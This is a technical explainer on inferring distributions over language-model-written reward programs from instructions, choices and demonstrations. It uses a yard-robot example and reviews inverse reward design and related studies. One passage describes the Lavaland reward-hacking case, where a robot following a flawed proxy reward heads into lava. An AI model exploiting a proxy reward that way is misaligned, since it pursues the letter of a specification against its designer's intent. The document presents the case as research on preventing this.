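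Both systems end with a single reward function and train the agent on it in the usual way. The uncertainty scores affect which functions get trials and which components get rewritten, but the agent never receives them. If a penalty for concrete appeared in four of ten candidate programs but not in the final one, the yard robot would still take Plan A, just as it would if none of the programs had included the penalty.

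## Inferring a distribution over reward programs from behaviour and feedback

To act on the disagreement between reward programs, an agent needs a weight for each program when it plans. The batch of ten yard programs gives starting weights of 0.8 for R1, 0.1 for R2 and 0.1 for R3. These weights describe what a language model tends to write after reading the instruction. The agent can then use Bayes' rule to update them with further evidence of what the user wants, such as the user's choice between two plans or a route they drive themselves.

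### Bayes' rule over programs

Suppose the evidence D consists of n observations, d₁ to dₙ, which are independent of one another for a user with a fixed objective. The program posterior then has one factor for each observation:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(d₁ | R) × … × P(dₙ | R).

Each likelihood, P(dᵢ | R), is the probability that a user who wanted what R rewards would have produced dᵢ. The formula uses ∝ ("is proportional to") because it omits the final division by the sum of the products.

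The total is easy to compute for three programs, but for all possible Python programs it is an infinite sum. Practical methods therefore either fix the program's form and vary a few numbers in it, or sample programs from a language model.

### Where the prior comes from

A probabilistic grammar can supply a prior over reward programs. It lists the ways to build each part of a program and gives each option a probability, for example 0.7 that a new line penalizes a surface and 0.3 that it rewards an event. A program's prior is the product of the probabilities of all the choices used to build it.

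Program length is another. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) favours short programs and cites Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, in which the best explanation of data is the shortest program that generates it. This guards against programs that merely list the observations, but it also lowers the prior of reward programs that include considerations the instruction left out, because each one takes extra code. If each additional token (a word or piece of a word) halves the prior, and the penalty for wet concrete takes ten tokens, R2 starts out about a thousand times less likely than R1.

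A language model can assign R2 a higher probability. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it. An extra line lowers this probability only slightly if it is a natural continuation of the code so far. The weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 are rough estimates of such probabilities from ten samples, so they depend on the temperature as well as the instruction.

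A realistic prior would reflect the goals that people have. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, collected 98 single-player games that people invented for a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. The researchers translated each game by hand into a program that takes a record of play and returns a score. Of the 126 structures in these games, the five most frequent accounted for 47.5% of all uses, while half appeared only once. Common sense also limited what people invented. They threw balls and stacked blocks, for example, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

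A grammar doesn't capture this common sense, since it allows "stack the balls" as well as "stack the blocks". Games that Davidson and colleagues sampled from their grammar alone were much worse than those from their full model. The full model scored each program on 89 features, with weights learned by comparing the human games with randomly corrupted copies, and then searched for varied programs with high scores. A group of 100 raters gave similar ratings to human games and generated games of the same types. They rated generated games of types that no participant had invented 1.2 to 1.4 points lower for human-likeness on a five-point scale.

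Davidson and colleagues suggest using such programs as a prior for inferring goals from behaviour. Their scores are not probabilities, but a planner could exponentiate and normalize them over a finite candidate set. Raters found the higher-scoring games less creative, so a prior fitted to typical goals may give too little weight to unusual ones. However, unusual elements, taken together, were common in this dataset.

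### From choices and demonstrations to new weights

If the likelihood assumed a perfectly rational user, a single slip could rule out the correct program for good. The usual model assumes instead that the user picks better plans more often:

P(x | R) = exp(β G_R(x)) / Σ_y exp(β G_R(y)).

Here G_R(x) is the return of plan x under program R, and the sum runs over all the plans the user could have picked. Researchers call such a user Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational. The number β describes how reliably the user picks the plan with the highest return. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high values the user almost always picks that plan.

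Suppose the user of the yard robot chooses Plan C, the slow route along the path, over Plan B, which crosses the grass. R1 gives Plan C a return of 2 and Plan B a return of 3, so with β = 1 the probability of this choice under R1 is e²/(e² + e³) = 0.27. R2 gives the two plans the same returns as R1, so the probability is also 0.27. Under R3, Plan B has a return of −15, so the user would almost certainly choose Plan C.

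| Program | Prior | Probability of choosing C over B | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.215 | 0.63 |
| R2 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.08 |
| R3 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.29 |

The probability of R3, the strict reading of "keep off the grass", nearly triples. The ratio of R1's probability to R2's stays at 8 to 1 because neither plan crosses wet concrete, but R2's probability still falls from 0.10 to 0.08 because the three probabilities must sum to one. As a result, the mean return of Plan A, which crosses the concrete, rises from 4.0 to 4.4. A robot that maximizes mean return would now favour driving through the concrete slightly more, even though the user has expressed no view on it.

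The result also depends on β. The posterior probability of R3 is 0.17 at β = 0.1 and 0.94 at β = 5, so a wrong value of β will make the posterior too confident or too cautious. Multiplying a program's returns by ten is equivalent to assuming a β ten times as large for a user who wants that program, so the programs need a common scale before the update. Adding a constant to a program's returns makes no difference, because it cancels in the fraction.

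A demonstration differs from a choice because the user has more alternatives. Suppose the user drives the robot along Plan C, with all four plans available, and the weights start again from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under R1 and R3, Plan A is much better than Plan C, so the probability of seeing Plan C is below 0.02. Under R2 it is 0.26. The posterior becomes 0.33 for R1, 0.63 for R2 and 0.04 for R3. The demonstration of Plan C therefore favours R2, whereas the user's earlier choice of Plan C over Plan B favoured R3.

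The second inference assumes that the user knew about the shortcut across the concrete. If they hadn't noticed it, the sum in the formula should leave out Plan A, and the demonstration would provide no evidence about concrete. A likelihood therefore depends on assumptions about what the user knew and could do, as well as what they wanted.

On a real robot, nobody can list all the trajectories a person might have taken, so *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a planner to estimate the likelihood of a demonstration. A vision-language model proposes Python programs from one to three demonstrations, and each program turns a scene into goals, ordered steps and constraints. The planner then scores how sensible the demonstration would be if each program were the person's intent. The score covers the choice of strategy, the quality of the movements, and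 whether the constraints are specific enough to make the demonstration more likely than plausible alternatives. The vision-language model uses the scores to propose better programs.

The system succeeded in new scenes more often than systems without this scoring, by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. These programs specify a task but assign it no numerical reward, so they cannot represent how many extra steps a clean slab is worth. The system also executes only the best-scoring program.

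When returns are hard to compute, a language model can estimate the likelihood directly. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system in which the model simulates what an agent with given preferences would do, then updates the probability of those preferences based on the agent's actual action. The system's hypotheses are about preferences rather than written as reward code.

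### Reward programs with holes

The infinite sum in Bayes' rule becomes more manageable if a person writes most of the program. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2021) ask an engineer for a sketch, which is a reward program with holes in place of some numbers. For the DoorKey task, the sketch lists events such as picking up the key, dropping it, unlocking the door and reaching the goal, and leaves the reward amounts as holes. The engineer also writes constraints on the holes. For example, no event may give more reward than reaching the goal, and an agent must not be able to gain reward overall by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

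A sampler then learns a probability distribution over the fillings from expert demonstrations. It is a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance come from a neural network, and its training repeats four steps:

1. An agent trains on the program at the mean of the distribution and produces trajectories.
2. The sampler draws several other fillings, and each resulting program scores the same trajectories.
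3. A separate neural network learns to tell the agent's trajectories from the expert's.
4. The sampler shifts towards fillings whose preferred trajectories that network would mistake for the expert's.

Zhou and Li derive this procedure as an approximation to a posterior. The prior is uniform over all fillings that satisfy the constraints, and the evidence is how hard it is to distinguish the behaviour each program rewards most from the expert's. In practice, training applies a penalty only when the mean filling breaks a constraint, so individual samples may still break it.

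The experiments covered three groups of MiniGrid tasks. With ten demonstrations, the method trained successful agents on all three, while agents trained with two established methods for learning rewards from demonstrations received almost no reward on DoorKey. One demonstration was enough for DoorKey and KeyCorridor. On ObstructedMaze, where the agent has to move obstacles and find hidden keys, six demonstrations worked about as well as ten, but performance dropped sharply with fewer than six. The learned programs also transferred to larger mazes, in one case from two rooms to nine.

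The reward amounts in the holes affected learning speed even when they satisfied the constraints. On a larger KeyCorridor maze, agents trained with random valid fillings learned more slowly than agents trained with the default reward, which is given only for success. Agents trained with the learned filling learned fastest.

In the yard example, an engineer might write R1 as a sketch with a hole for the grass penalty. Filling the hole with 2 gives R1 and filling it with 20 gives R3, so the distribution would represent uncertainty about how much the grass matters. The sketch can't produce R2, because it has no line for concrete.

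Zhou and Li also discard the distribution at the end, training the final agent on the mean filling and returning only that program. Their experiments measure the agents' performance but do not test whether the variance reflects real uncertainty about the expert's rewards.

### Proposing programs, weighting them and resampling

A language model can write the structure of a program as well as the numbers in it. The general method for turning its output into an approximate posterior is importance sampling, with a resampling step for when the sample runs thin:

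1. The model reads the evidence and proposes K programs.
2. Each program R receives the weight P(R) P(D | R) / q(R | D), where q is the probability with which the model proposed it.
3. When a new observation arrives, its likelihood multiplies each program's weight.
4. If a few programs hold nearly all the weight, the model reads all the evidence so far and proposes replacements, which receive weights in the same way.

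Dividing by q prevents double counting. Eight of the ten yard programs behave like R1, so R1 already has eight times the influence of R2. Multiplying each copy by a prior of 0.8 as well would count the model's bias toward R1 twice.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², shows when to resample. It is 10 for ten equally weighted programs, 7.1 after the user chooses Plan C over Plan B, and 2.5 after the demonstration of Plan C. It is so low after the demonstration because one program holds most of the weight, which makes most of the posterior depend on that program's details.

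Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, applied this approach to concepts stated in English. In the Number Game, people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge whether other numbers belong too. OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, proposed descriptions such as "powers of two" and translated each into Python code that tested which numbers from 1 to 100 it covered. The likelihood treats the examples as random draws from the concept, apart from a small allowance for noise. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the likelihood of "powers of two", which has 7 members, is about (50/7)⁴ ≈ 2,600 times that of "even numbers", which has 50.

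With 50 to 100 proposals, the weighted predictions came close to the average judgements of eight people. The fit was best when Ellis tuned the prior on human answers, but an untuned language model still gave a decent fit. Proposals written without seeing the examples gave a poor fit, because there are too many possible concepts to guess blindly. Putting the prior on Python code instead of English made the fit significantly worse, even after tuning. This suggests that the probability of an English description may be a better guide to human intent than the probability of the code that implements it, though eight people judging numbers is a narrow test.

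Ellis could not get q from his strongest proposal models, so he removed duplicates and weighted each distinct hypothesis by its prior and likelihood alone. In the yard example, this would leave one copy each of R1, R2 and R3. If they also had equal priors, the choice of Plan C over Plan B would give R3 a posterior of 0.65 instead of 0.29. Removing duplicates makes the explicit prior more important because sampling frequencies no longer affect the weights.

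#### Programs that describe behaviour

Jha and colleagues used the method to predict what other agents will do next. Their system, ROTE, uses a language model to write Python programs that would reproduce the actions seen so far. Each program outputs one action at every step. The likelihood assigns that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, so an occasional wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out. ROTE then predicts by a weighted vote among the most likely programs.

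In a grid world where agents followed ten handwritten scripts, such as patrolling or collecting blocks of one colour, ROTE predicted actions more accurately than the three alternatives tested. In a separate study, 25 people predicted the next moves of other people acting out the same scripts, and ROTE was about as accurate as they were overall. People were better at predicting some behaviour, including a clockwise patrol and moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Resampling improved accuracy when the initial batch was small, but helped less with larger batches, probably because they already contained enough variety.

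ROTE infers policies, which predict actions without explaining their purpose. After seeing Plan C, it might propose "follow the path to the dock". That program fits the evidence perfectly but assigns no value to the other plans, so if a fallen branch blocked the path, the robot could not tell whether grass or concrete was less bad. Reward programs allow that comparison, but their likelihoods take more work because they require computing what a user with those rewards would have done.

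A baseline in *RevengeBench* (2026) uses a similar scoring method, with a mild preference for shorter code, but keeps only the best of five candidate policies. This may be good enough for predicting one agent, but it discards the alternatives that matter for cautious planning.

#### When the proposals fail

Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, studied a learner that picks its own evidence. In their version of the Number Game, the learner asks whether a number between 0 and 100 fits a hidden rule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash proposes rules as Python functions. With a limit of 50 queries, they compared queries chosen to be as informative as possible, queries that the leading rule predicts will get a "yes", and random queries.

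Informative queries worked best for several compound rules. Finding "multiples of 3 or 7" took 8 informative queries or 13 random ones, and the strategy of choosing queries expected to get a "yes" never finished. Informative queries were often worse on simple rules, such as "multiples of 4", which took 7 informative queries but 2 random ones. No strategy found "one less than a prime" or "twice a square minus 2". The results include no measure of variation between runs, so small differences may be chance.

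Chari and Pattanaik attribute the poor results on simple rules to what they call a support-mismatch trap. An informative answer eliminates most of the current programs, so the language model has to propose new ones that fit an unusual set of examples, and many of its proposals are invalid or too specific.

In one run, the correct rule was "multiples of 4", but the learner gave "powers of 2" a probability of 1.00 for three rounds in a row. It recovered only when it queried 36, which is a multiple of 4 but not a power of 2. A learner that stopped at the paper's threshold of 0.95 would have returned the wrong rule.

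The likelihood may have contributed to this error. Like Ellis's, it favours narrow rules on the assumption that the positive examples are random draws from the concept. But here the learner chose the numbers itself, so both rules predict a "yes" for 64 with certainty. The formula still multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of 2" by 26/7, because that rule covers 7 numbers in the range and the other covers 26. The same mistake could occur in the yard if the robot showed the user two plans and then treated the user's choice as a choice among all routes.

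Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, tested the approach on a larger scale, with 1,114 hidden Python functions. Their system uses a language model both as the prior and to propose programs, groups programs that give the same outputs, and requests the correct output on informative inputs. It stops when one group holds more than half the weight. With five of the six models tested, the system found the correct function more often than the model did when it chose its own queries and decided when to stop. The largest gain was 22 percentage points, and the highest accuracy was 41.5%.

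Depending on the model, between 34% and 63% of runs ended with the wrong program. One cause was an overconfident prior. The leading group was correct far less often than its share of the weight implied. Chan and Cotterell prove that, with exact calculations, their method returns a wrong group only if that group had a higher prior than the correct one and fits every answer received. R1 meets both conditions relative to R2 until some evidence involves concrete. In other runs, none of the sampled programs fitted the examples. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was the most accurate, so today's strongest models would probably make fewer of these errors.

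### Searching for a single accurate reward program

A system can also use demonstrations to find reward code without computing a posterior. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of expert trajectories and a set of random ones. A language model writes an initial population of reward programs, and a fitness score measures how well each program gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the others. The model revises promising programs after seeing the states they score badly, and the system keeps the fittest. On some tasks, the system also trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples.

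On 20 tasks in BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds, eight expert trajectories per task were enough to find programs that separated expert states from negative ones perfectly on new data. Agents trained on these programs usually did as well as agents trained on the true reward. One exception was a task that required opening a matching door, where they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. A program can therefore classify the available trajectories correctly and still be a poor reward for training, perhaps because the agent reaches states that neither set contains. GRACE also did worse than the true reward on a simulated humanoid, which Sapora and colleagues attribute to the language model's difficulty with long lists of numbers.

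GRACE doesn't maintain a distribution over intent. During the search, it picks programs to revise with probability proportional to exp(f), where f is a program's fitness. This resembles a posterior with a uniform prior, except that f is an average over examples, whereas a log-likelihood is a sum. With ten times as many demonstrations, a posterior would become much more concentrated, but GRACE's probabilities would stay about the same if the programs' fitness did. GRACE uses these probabilities only to guide the search, then returns the fittest program.

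The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What each program or hypothesis specifies | Evidence | What it uses in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Li | Rewards | Expert trajectories | Mean of the distribution |
| Sapora and colleagues | Rewards | Expert and other trajectories | Fittest program |
| Zandonati and colleagues | Goals and constraints | One to three demonstrations | Best-scoring program |
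| Jha and colleagues | An agent's actions | Observed actions | Weighted vote of likely programs |
| Ellis | A concept | Example numbers | Weighted average of all hypotheses |
| Chari and Pattanaik | A concept | Answers about numbers | Most likely program |
| Chan and Cotterell | Outputs for given inputs | Input-output pairs | One program from the leading group |

Only Zhou and Li's method and GRACE infer reward programs, and each returns a single program. The two methods that average over several hypotheses predict actions or judgements about concepts. A planner could in principle average over a posterior of sampled reward programs, but none of these experiments shows how well that would work in practice.

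### Language and demonstrations together

The yard robot has an instruction and, in one of the examples above, a demonstration, and each can resolve ambiguity in the other. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The instruction "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid. If the demonstrated path curves around the laptop, the demonstrator may have been avoiding the laptop, may have been keeping close to something else, or may simply like curves. Together, the instruction and the path point to "Stay away from the laptop".

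To combine them, the system gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstrated trajectory and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 writes a clearer instruction that explains why the person departed from the shortest path. GPT-4o then marks which parts of the robot's state matter for that instruction, such as the positions of the mug and the laptop. A neural network learns a reward from the demonstrations and is penalised if its output changes when an irrelevant part of the state changes. The likelihood is the same noisily rational model as before.

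In tests with six preferences and deliberately vague instructions, the clarified instruction was correct 76.4% of the time. Clarification raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for marking the relevant parts of the state from 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for fully clear instructions. In a separate test with clear instructions, the method needed on average 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a system that used language only as an additional input.

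The same comparison works in the yard, where the shortest route, Plan A, doesn't touch the grass. If the user drives Plan C, "keep off the grass" cannot explain the four extra steps, but a wish to protect the concrete can. A language model given the instruction, the route and the shortcut might therefore propose R2 even if R2 appeared in none of the first ten programs. In Bayesian terms, the language determines which programs are plausible, and the demonstration changes their weights.

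Masked IRL learns a single neural reward function instead of keeping those weights. GPT-5 gave an average of only 1.12 readings per instruction-demonstration pair, although its answers were wrong almost a quarter of the time. Hwang and colleagues suggest adding explicit uncertainty estimates in future work. A robot deciding whether to cross the concrete could benefit more from a second reading with a modest probability than from a slightly better first guess.

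## Treating a written reward as evidence of what was meant

A reward program is evidence of what its designer wants. Inverse reward design, a 2017 method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, infers from the program what the designer probably intended.

How much a reward program reveals about its designer's intent depends on where she tested it. In one example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt. The robot later meets lava, which her program does not penalize. A program with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on every map she considered, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

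### The likelihood and the posterior

Let R̃ be the program the designer wrote, M̃ the training environment she had in mind, and R* the intended objective. The likelihood is

P(R̃ | R*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[G_R*(x)]),

where x is the behaviour of a robot that follows R̃ in M̃. A designer is therefore more likely to write a program if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by her own standard. As in the model of a user choosing between plans, β describes how reliable she is.

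Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over intended objectives:

P(R* | R̃, M̃) ∝ P(R*) exp(β E[G_R*(x)]) / Z(R*).

The normalizing constant Z(R*) is the sum of exp(β E[G_R*(x′)]) over every program the designer could have written, where x′ is the behaviour each program produces in M̃. Without it, the posterior would favour objectives that give high returns to everything. For example, an objective that adds 10 to every plan's return under R1 expresses the same preferences as R1, but with β = 1 it would get about 22,000 times the weight if dividing by Z didn't cancel the difference.

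Z is hard to compute because it sums over what may be infinitely many programs, and finding the behaviour each one produces means solving a planning problem. The sum also has to be recomputed for every candidate objective.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that returns are linear. Each trajectory has a list of feature counts φ, each reward function has a list of weights w, and the return is w·φ, the sum of each count times its weight. The yard programs fit this form, with features for steps, grass cells, other delicate cells and arrival. R1 has the weights (−1, −2, 0, 10), R2 has (−1, −2, −20, 10) and R3 has (−1, −20, 0, 10).

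They then approximate Z in two ways. One is to sample N possible proxies, plan with each and store the resulting feature counts φᵢ. The estimate for a candidate w is

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ),

where φ_w comes from planning with w itself. Adding that first term improved the results. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a reason: the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the one planned for w. The stored counts can be reused, so each new candidate requires only one more planning problem.

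The other approximation replaces the sum over programs with an integral over trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This is the constant used in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. In effect, the robot computes how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, where β is larger when the designer is assumed to be more reliable.

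### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The true objective was to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava.

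In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. Any weight on the lava indicator would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior left that weight uncertain.

In the reward-hacking condition, two sensors each classified cells as target, dirt or grass, and they always agreed in training. At test time, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A robot that followed the proxy literally could head for the lava because the proxy relied on a single sensor. Under inverse reward design, a reward based on the other sensor was just as likely, so the robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

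The hidden-terrain conditions replaced each cell's terrain indicators with 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and she forgot about lava. In one version, she fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognize those terrains and assigned the rewards to its outputs.

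In the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the proxy literally. The result with raw observations was similar. The paper shows the fractions only as bar charts, without exact values, on axes that run to 0.4 for the conditions with terrain indicators and to 0.8 for the hidden-terrain conditions.

All the methods did worse with classifier features. The classifier had no category for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. The inference then used the classified terrain, which had lost much of the information that distinguished lava from the other terrains.

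The success in the other conditions also depended on the robot planning for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior. If the prior treats positive and negative weights on lava alike, they average to zero, and a robot that maximized the mean return would be indifferent to lava. Worst-case planning avoids lava, but it would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

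Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe several limits of their method. It uses linear rewards, and it can work well only if the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, for example, a linear reward over those three numbers would probably not express the designer's preferences. The inference also has to solve planning problems explicitly, which is slow in complex environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of designer error, which assumes something close to independent random mistakes, and they simulated the designers in their experiments. They left systematic errors and studies with people to future work.

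### The yard robot

Suppose a designer wrote R1 and tested it in a yard with nothing but paved path. The only plans there are C, which delivers the crate along the path, and D, which stays put. All three possible programs rank C first, with a return of 2, so each would have been an equally good choice whatever the designer wanted. The likelihood of R1 is therefore 1/3 under every intended objective, and the posterior equals the prior.

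The next table shows the posterior in richer training yards, assuming that the designer was choosing among these three programs, the robot follows the best plan, and β = 1. Each group of three numbers gives the probabilities of R1, R2 and R3.

| Surfaces in the training yard | Best plan under R1, R2, R3 | Posterior from equal priors | Posterior from priors of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | C, C, C | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
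| Path and grass | B, B, C | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.00 |
| Path, grass and wet concrete | A, B, A | 0.49, 0.00, 0.51 | 0.89, 0.00, 0.11 |

Adding grass nearly rules out R3, because a designer who wanted a near-absolute ban would have seen the robot cross the grass under R1. Adding grass doesn't distinguish R1 from R2, though. Adding concrete nearly rules out R2 but makes R3 plausible again, because under both R1 and R3 the robot now takes the shortcut across the concrete and avoids the grass. A larger training yard therefore doesn't always reduce uncertainty about each surface.

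In the path-only yard, the prior alone determines how cautious the robot is. With equal priors, the mean returns are −0.67 for Plan A, −3 for Plan B, 2 for Plan C and 0 for Plan D, so even a robot that maximizes the mean takes the path. With the same written program and test yard but priors of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, Plan A has a mean of 4 and the robot drives through the concrete. Plan A beats Plan C on average whenever the probability of R2 is below 0.2.

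A designer can provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, multiply the likelihoods of these rewards, assuming that the designer bases each one only on the true objective and its own environment. They compared this with designing one reward for all the environments in two studies, one with grid worlds and one with a robot arm. Participants saw the desired behaviour and had to find rewards that reproduced it. Designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting plans had 69.8% less regret (the return lost by not taking the best plan) in new environments. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

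In the yard, a designer could write a second program for a place with only path and wet concrete. If she wrote R2 for that place, the probability of R2 would rise from 0.1 to 0.92.

### When a language model is the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who knows what she wants and writes the reward herself. When a language model writes the code, the user first expresses her intent as an instruction, and the model then turns that instruction into code. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) similarly separates the user's description of a task, such as "make humanoids stand up", from an expert's coded test of success, such as whether the torso is above a certain height.

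For an instruction u and a program c, the probability of the code given the intent is

P(c | R*) = Σᵤ P(u | R*, M_user) P(c | u, M_prompt).

M_user is the environment the user was picturing, and M_prompt is the one described in the language model's prompt. The first factor models how people phrase requests, and the second models how the language model turns requests into code, so a single β cannot describe both.

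The equation also limits what generated code can reveal. If the language model receives only the instruction and a description of the environment, its code depends on the user's intent only through the instruction. A robot that already has the instruction then learns nothing more about the user from the code:

P(R* | u, c) = P(R* | u).

The programs are still useful because interpreting an instruction is difficult and a language model has learned a great deal about what people usually mean. They are samples of possible interpretations, which a planner can use to estimate P(R* | u).

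If the user watches a robot trained on R1 and approves, that approval is new evidence because it depends on the user's intent, and the Lavaland likelihood is a reasonable model of it. But approval in a path-only yard would leave all three objectives as likely as before. If an automatic fitness function selects the program, as in Eureka, the winning program is evidence about the fitness function, which someone other than the user may have written.

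### From intent to instruction

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, applied the same inference to language. Their speaker advises a listener who is picking mushrooms, and chooses words according to the reward the listener will earn as a result. The utility of an utterance is

U = U_present + (H − 1) U_future,

where U_present is the listener's expected reward in the patch they can both see, U_future is the average over other possible patches, and the horizon H is the number of patches the speaker has in mind. The speaker can give an instruction, such as to pick a particular mushroom, or describe a feature, such as by saying that blue mushrooms are bad.

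In simulations, speakers with a horizon of more than two patches used only descriptions. A listener who knew the horizon could infer the speaker's preferences from the utterance and did better than one who took the words literally. When the speaker considered only the visible patch but the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener overgeneralized and did worse than the literal one. Inferring the horizon along with the preferences reduced this risk. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) similarly models speakers as choosing words both to prompt the right action and to describe their preferences.

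Results with human speakers were more mixed. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) compared literal and inferential listeners on 2,772 utterances from an experiment. Inference raised the average reward by 0.423 on the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.067 on the 1,569 descriptions. The wording of a request may therefore contain less hidden information than a model of an ideal speaker implies.

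The horizon matters when interpreting the yard user's failure to mention concrete. Suppose a user who minds tracks in the concrete would mention it with probability 0.9 if they had it in view, and never if they had forgotten it. If the two cases are equally likely, this user omits it with probability 0.55, so the omission multiplies the odds of R2 against R1 by 0.55. The factor would be 0.1 if the user certainly had the concrete in view, and 1 if they certainly did not.

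### From instruction to code

The Lavaland likelihood makes a program less probable the more harm it does in the training environment. This is a poor model of a language model that repeatedly leaves out the same kind of consideration. In the yard with all three surfaces, if the language model writes R1, the Lavaland likelihood reduces the odds of R2 against R1 by a factor of about 12 million. Suppose that, half the time, the language model omits surfaces the instruction does not mention, even when the user cares about them. The omission should then only halve those odds. Using the Lavaland formula unchanged would make the robot almost certain that the concrete was safe to cross.

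Generated code does contain recurring errors, such as the reward flooding that Wang and colleagues found. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira and Vieira, 2026) examined 86,726 general programming samples from seven language models, all with compilation or runtime errors, and found that the code often lacked basic input validation or memory-safety checks. A missing penalty for concrete is a similar kind of omission, although the study did not cover reward programs.

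Language models can also repeat an error so consistently that sampling reveals no disagreement. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples for each question that a model had answered wrongly and looked for cases where every sample gave the same wrong answer. Inconsistent errors became rarer in larger models, but these consistent errors did not. They then tested semantic entropy, which applies the entropy formula used for the yard programs to groups of answers with the same meaning. For one model on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 at detecting inconsistent errors and 0.46 at detecting consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

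Reasoning before answering can make a model's wrong answers more likely to agree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with it on. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%.

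These experiments used questions with known answers. An instruction that omits a preference may not contain enough information to recover it, so stronger reasoning might increase agreement about intent without improving accuracy. A stronger reasoning model could then write ten programs like R1 where a weaker one would have written eight.

### The environment behind the code

Applying inverse reward design to generated code requires knowing which environment the code was meant to suit. The usual prompt includes a Python abstraction of the environment, according to the survey *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). That abstraction is one candidate for this environment, M̃. If it lists `wet_concrete` among the possible surfaces, a program that ignores concrete is at least weak evidence that the language model interpreted the instruction as permitting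 it, but if it lists only path and grass, the omission is very little evidence of that.

A description in a prompt is still weaker than a test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the written reward produces nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment, but a language model writes its first draft without observing any behaviour. Many of the DoorKey rewards that Wang and colleagues sampled failed in the environment they were written for. The assumption is more plausible after a search has trained agents on the programs and discarded the ones that failed, but M̃ is then the environment used in the search.

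*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* instead assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts. This may suit code written from a one-line instruction, with no information about the yard. But it leaves out what inverse reward design relies on, which is that a designer's omissions depend on the environment she considered when writing the reward.

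### Whether ten programs count as ten observations

Ratner and colleagues can multiply likelihoods because they assume that each reward is a separate attempt by someone who knows the objective. But ten rewards sampled from one prompt come from the same instruction, environment description and language model, so they share any omission in the instruction.

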